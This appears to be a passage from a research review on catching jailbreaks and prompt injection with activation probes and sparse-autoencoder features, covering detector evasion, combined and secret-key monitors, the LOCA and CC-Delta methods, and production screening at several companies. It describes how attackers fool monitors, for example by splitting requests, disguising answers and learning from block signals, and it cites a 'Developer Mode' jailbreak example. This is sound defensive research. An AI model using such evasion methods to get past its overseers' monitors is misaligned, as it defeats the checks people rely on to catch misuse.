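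An attack that must evade detection may achieve less. Bailey and colleagues found some evidence of this, since evading the monitors made a model worse at writing database queries. They also found that some probe designs held up better than others, though none was fully robust.

There is similar evidence for attacks that evade text classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied two attacks that get past an earlier version of Anthropic's filters by breaking up the request and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions with four answer options fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

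The gap between the two attacks also weakens the argument. If one disguise lowers the model's performance by 25 points and another by 42, a third may lower it by much less. And the loss matters only for tasks that are hard for the model. Forwarding an email takes so little skill that an attacker who injects that instruction could accept a large drop in the model's ability.

### Combining detectors

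An attacker who faces several detectors has to fool all of them with the same input. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But errors that are independent on existing attacks may not stay independent when an attacker optimises against both detectors at once. In the SAEgis experiments, combining layers restored much of the lost recall, but the experiments used only existing attacks, so they don't show whether combining layers would help as much against an attacker who optimises against all of them.

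Anthropic ran the closest test of combined detectors against people trying to defeat them. Cunningham and colleagues paired a dense probe on Claude's activations with a separate language model that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to extract weapons information, the errors of these two detectors were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than either alone. Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a version of this system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. No tester found a single jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

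Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 tries against an older system that used only text classifiers. At that rate, we would expect about 3.7 in 198,000 tries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably harder to beat, but the count alone is weak evidence. We also can't isolate the probe's effect, because the text classifiers changed too. An absence of successful attacks can also be misleading. Testers in the same programme found no jailbreak that worked on all the questions for an intermediate version, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

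All of this concerns dense probes and text classifiers. An SAE-based detector might add less to such a combination, because it reads the same activations as a dense probe and could easily fail on the same inputs.

### Keeping the detector secret

Hiding the model's weights prevents an attacker from calculating directly which changes would lower a detector's score. Hiding only the dictionary protects less, because anyone with the weights can train another dictionary on the same activations, and it may learn many of the same features. Hiding the dictionary may still offer some protection. In Saiyed and colleagues' experiments, suffixes made for an unmodified model usually worked less well on a version with an SAE inserted.

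Aremu and colleagues tried to create a secret that an attacker can't work out from the original model. They drew a random direction in activation space as the key, then fine-tuned the model so that its activations point along the key during harmful responses and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures how closely the activations match the key. In the tests, attackers knew the method and the original model and could practise on detectors with other keys, but could not see or query the real one.

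At a false positive rate of 1%, these attackers evaded every monitor without a key at least 79% of the time, and the monitor with a key less than half as often. One of the monitors without a key was a dense probe trained on the same data and layers, so the secret key itself probably accounts for much of the difference. Detection was still unreliable with the key. Even on four kinds of attack built without knowledge of the monitors, the monitor with a key missed 34% to 68% of harmful responses, and on one of the four the dense probe missed fewer.

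Secrecy also becomes less effective if the attacker can see alarms. A service that blocks flagged inputs reveals whether each attempt was flagged, and researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that an automated attack can use this information alone to get past the strongest safeguards companies have deployed. An operator can hide alarms by logging them silently, but then the monitor can't stop an attack as it happens. When attackers do learn from alarms, each failed attempt gives the operator a flagged input and an account to investigate.

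## Using features to explain and act on a flagged input

An operator investigating a flagged input needs to know what triggered the flag. A dense probe returns only a score, which doesn't show whether the prompt resembles a request for malware or merely contains odd wording. So even if dense probes are better detectors, a dictionary could still help explain the flag, or correct the model's response without blocking the prompt.

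### Naming features after an alarm

Rahman, who found in a benchmark that dense probes outperformed SAE features, proposes a method called InterpGuard that uses both. A dense probe checks every prompt, and its AUROC was 0.957 on jailbreak datasets left out of training. InterpGuard runs the SAE only on prompts the probe flags, then lists the most active features and looks up their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The SAE's weakness as a detector doesn't affect which prompts are flagged, because only the probe is used for that.

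For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related description. This figure means little without the rate for harmless prompts, which Rahman's summary of the results doesn't give. If 10% of harmless prompts also had such a feature, finding one would raise the odds that a prompt is harmful almost tenfold. If 90% had one, it would raise them by only 9%. The rate could well be high, because ten features are checked for each prompt. If each feature independently had a 20% chance of a safety-related description, 89% of prompts would have at least one.

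The most useful comparison would be with harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake, since an analyst sees only flagged prompts. For example, a nurse's question about overdoses could trigger a false alarm and activate the same features as a harmful request.

The most active features also need not be the ones that raised the probe's score. If w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ the direction of feature i, the score (apart from the probe's own constant) splits into

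w · h = Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · b_dec + w · (h − ĥ)

Each feature contributes zᵢ (w · dᵢ) to the score. Suppose a "weapons" feature has strength 8 and w · dᵢ = 0.05, while a "role-play" feature has strength 2 and w · dᵢ = 0.9. The first contributes 0.4 and the second 1.8, but a list sorted by strength puts "weapons" first. The last term is the contribution of the reconstruction error, which no feature can explain. It could be large, because Rahman found that the SAE fails to reconstruct much of the variation that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Sorting features by their contribution and reporting the last term beside them would explain the alarm better, with almost no extra computation.

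Even a correct explanation of why an input was flagged may not explain why the attack worked. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) shows that signals of harm can persist in a model's activations when a jailbreak succeeds. A feature named "violence" therefore describes the request but doesn't show why the model complied.

### Finding the changes that restore refusal

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method that starts with a plain request the model refuses and a jailbreak version it answers. LOCA then searches for a small set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that makes the model refuse again.

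Each change copies part of an activation from the plain request into the jailbreak. Let h_j be the activation at one token of the jailbreak, h_o the activation at a matching token of the plain request, and v a dictionary direction of length 1. The new activation is

h_j′ = h_j + v (v · (h_o − h_j))

This sets the amount of v to its value in the plain request and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

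Testing every token with every direction would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effects. It uses the KL divergence D, which here measures how far the model's predictions for the first token of its reply differ between the two prompts. The expected change in D is

ΔD ≈ (∇D · v) × (v · (h_o − h_j))

The first factor is how quickly D changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the activation moves. LOCA makes the change expected to reduce D the most, recalculates the gradients and repeats, up to 20 times.

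In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes were enough on average to restore refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, from layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, average the gradients over all tokens and choose all the changes at once. They usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes.

In one example, a jailbreak prompt told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to buy firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a feature that is normally active after harmful chat requests, and weakening a feature for requests to write code. A list of active features would probably mislead an analyst here. The jailbreak had weakened the first feature, so it might not appear, and the code feature would look irrelevant to a question about guns.

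The explanation was much less clear at layer 3, where LOCA made five changes. These involved features for generic text, website newsletters and chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

Matching the words of the two prompts at random worked as well as matching them in order, so a change at a particular word doesn't show that the word differs meaningfully from its counterpart. In the firearms example, there were tens of millions of possible combinations of token and direction, so a few effective changes might exist even among directions that mean nothing to a person. A comparison with random directions would test this, but Kumar and Ahuja compare only different ways of choosing among dictionary directions.

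LOCA also measures refusal by the first token of the reply, which fails when a refusal and a harmful answer start with the same token. In one jailbreak, the requested set of writing tasks started with "I. Sonnet", and the model's refusal started with "I cannot". The first words matched in 10% of successful jailbreaks for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2 2B.

The main obstacle for an operator is that LOCA needs a plain version of the request, one that the model refuses. An analyst could write one for most jailbreaks, but an injected instruction such as "forward this to Anna" has no such version, because the model would rightly obey it if it came from the user.

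### Steering features instead of blocking

Assogba and colleagues use features to change the model's behaviour directly. Their method, CC-Delta, compares harmful requests with copies placed inside a jailbreak template. For each pair, it averages each feature's strength over only the words of the request, which are identical in both versions, and subtracts the jailbreak average from the plain one to measure the template's effect.

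CC-Delta then uses a statistical test to keep the features that shift consistently in one direction across 2,020 pairs. Before ranking features, it discards those that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the templates' formatting. It ranks the rest by median shift divided by standard deviation and selects the top n.

To steer the model, CC-Delta adds the average shift Δ to the selected features, multiplied by a strength α, and decodes the result. It also adds back the reconstruction error, so the model loses nothing that the SAE failed to capture. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, all of this simplifies to

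h′ = h + α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ)

where m is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The added vector is the same for every token, so an operator can calculate it once and doesn't need the SAE while the model runs. In effect, the dictionary is a tool for choosing a good dense steering vector.

The table compares CC-Delta with a written reminder to behave responsibly and with dense steering, which adds the average difference between the activations of plain and jailbreak prompts. Both steering methods use the settings that gave the highest safety score without lowering any of three measures of ordinary ability by more than 10 points. The figures in brackets are scores for following instructions.

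| Safety (instruction following) | Unmodified | Written reminder | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9 (65.7) | 60.1 (67.7) | 60.4 (55.9) | 63.3 (56.4) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2 (81.1) | 63.8 (80.6) | 70.1 (73.1) | 70.5 (71.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 (84.5) | 77.3 (84.8) | 67.4 (84.4) | 74.1 (77.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 (80.2) | 64.1 (82.0) | 57.3 (71.5) | 70.4 (72.8) |

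CC-Delta outperformed dense steering by a wide margin on Llama and Qwen, but only slightly on the Gemma models. On Llama, the written reminder made the model safer than either method did, without reducing its abilities. CC-Delta harmed instruction following most, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than 3 points at these settings. Stronger steering raised safety to about 99 on every model, but fluency fell from almost 100 to 20 or less, so the models were safe largely because they no longer wrote usable text.

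Assogba and colleagues also tested PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly revises a jailbreak in response to the target's replies. When each ability measure was allowed to fall by up to 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while dense steering raised it to 18. With a 10-point limit, CC-Delta scored between 25 and 36 on the four models. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to the prompts, scored higher on every model, between 36 and 39. That comparison favours the filter, because the ability scores don't count ordinary prompts that it would wrongly block.

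The selected features are hard to interpret. For Llama, the top 25 include features described as being about free speech law, musicians and health-conscious drinks. An analyst choosing features by description would have missed most of them. The jailbreak templates weakened all 25, and only six were active on any jailbreak prompt in the training data, which again suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features. The features may reflect something simpler than harm, such as the request's position at the start of the prompt. The top 12 have nearly equal average strengths on plain requests, so they may all respond to the same thing.

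CC-Delta steers every prompt. If an operator applied it only to flagged prompts, ordinary users would lose quality only when their prompts were flagged by mistake. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* describes a related method with a two-gate controller, and reports more refusals of harmful requests with few refusals of harmless ones. Neither approach suits prompt injection well, because both make the model more likely to refuse. An assistant that finds an injected instruction in an email it is summarizing should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

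### A deployment for personal data

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. This is the best-documented commercial use of a dictionary-based detector, though it involves no attacker. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls it the first known business use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models.

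For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones. They used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the agent's main model. Classifiers trained on SAE features lost less recall on real messages than those trained on raw activations, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. A smaller language model Goodfire fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE classifier, and more items when partial matches counted.

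Goodfire suggests several reasons why features did better here than in most earlier comparisons. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the task was to label individual tokens, and many messages were in Japanese. The dictionary was also smaller, with 8 features per activation dimension instead of the more common 32. In English-only tests on synthetic data, the features had no advantage.

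This deployment shows that a dictionary can run in a commercial product and handle a change in the data. It provides little evidence about crafted inputs, since customers who type their addresses aren't trying to hide them. Goodfire describes the classifier's features as very interpretable but doesn't report the interpretability results, so the deployment is not yet evidence that features help explain an alarm.

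### What screens live traffic

Anthropic and Google have both run dense probes on live traffic to look for misuse. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues tested a system that combines a dense probe with a language model. They ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025, without acting on its decisions. The probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to the language model for a second check. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those the probe sent on. It used about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier checking everything. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time.

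Google's probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini are also dense. Kramár and colleagues found that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model for the same job. Using the probes and sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using Flash for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *AASE* (2026), a Google proposal, extends lightweight probes to prompt injection by checking an agent's actions.

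OpenAI instead uses two classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast one first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and one that needs more compute examines only the content that does.

None of these systems is described as using a sparse dictionary, and Cunningham and colleagues mention classifiers based on SAE features only as related work. The companies may use dictionaries internally without saying so, but cost alone gives them a reason to prefer dense probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the arithmetic for a probe and for a small separate model. The other rows apply the same rule, two operations per weight, to activations with 4,096 dimensions:

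| Detector | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Dense probe, one layer | 8,000 |
| Dense probe, 46 layers | 377,000 |
| SAE encoder, 32,768 features | 268 million |
| SAE encoder, 131,072 features | 1.1 billion |
| Separate model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |

An SAE therefore takes less compute than a separate model but thousands of times more than a probe. Similarly, Goodfire's classifier cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as larger language models with similar accuracy, although a dense probe on the same small model would save about as much.

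The amount of computation matters much less if the SAE runs only after an alarm. If the larger encoder processed only the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's system would refuse, and these were of average length, it would add about 540,000 operations per token of total traffic, not much more than the 46-layer probe. LOCA takes about seven seconds per explanation, so explaining the 500 refusals in a million exchanges would take about an hour on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. An analyst would need far longer to write a plain version of each request and check what the features mean.
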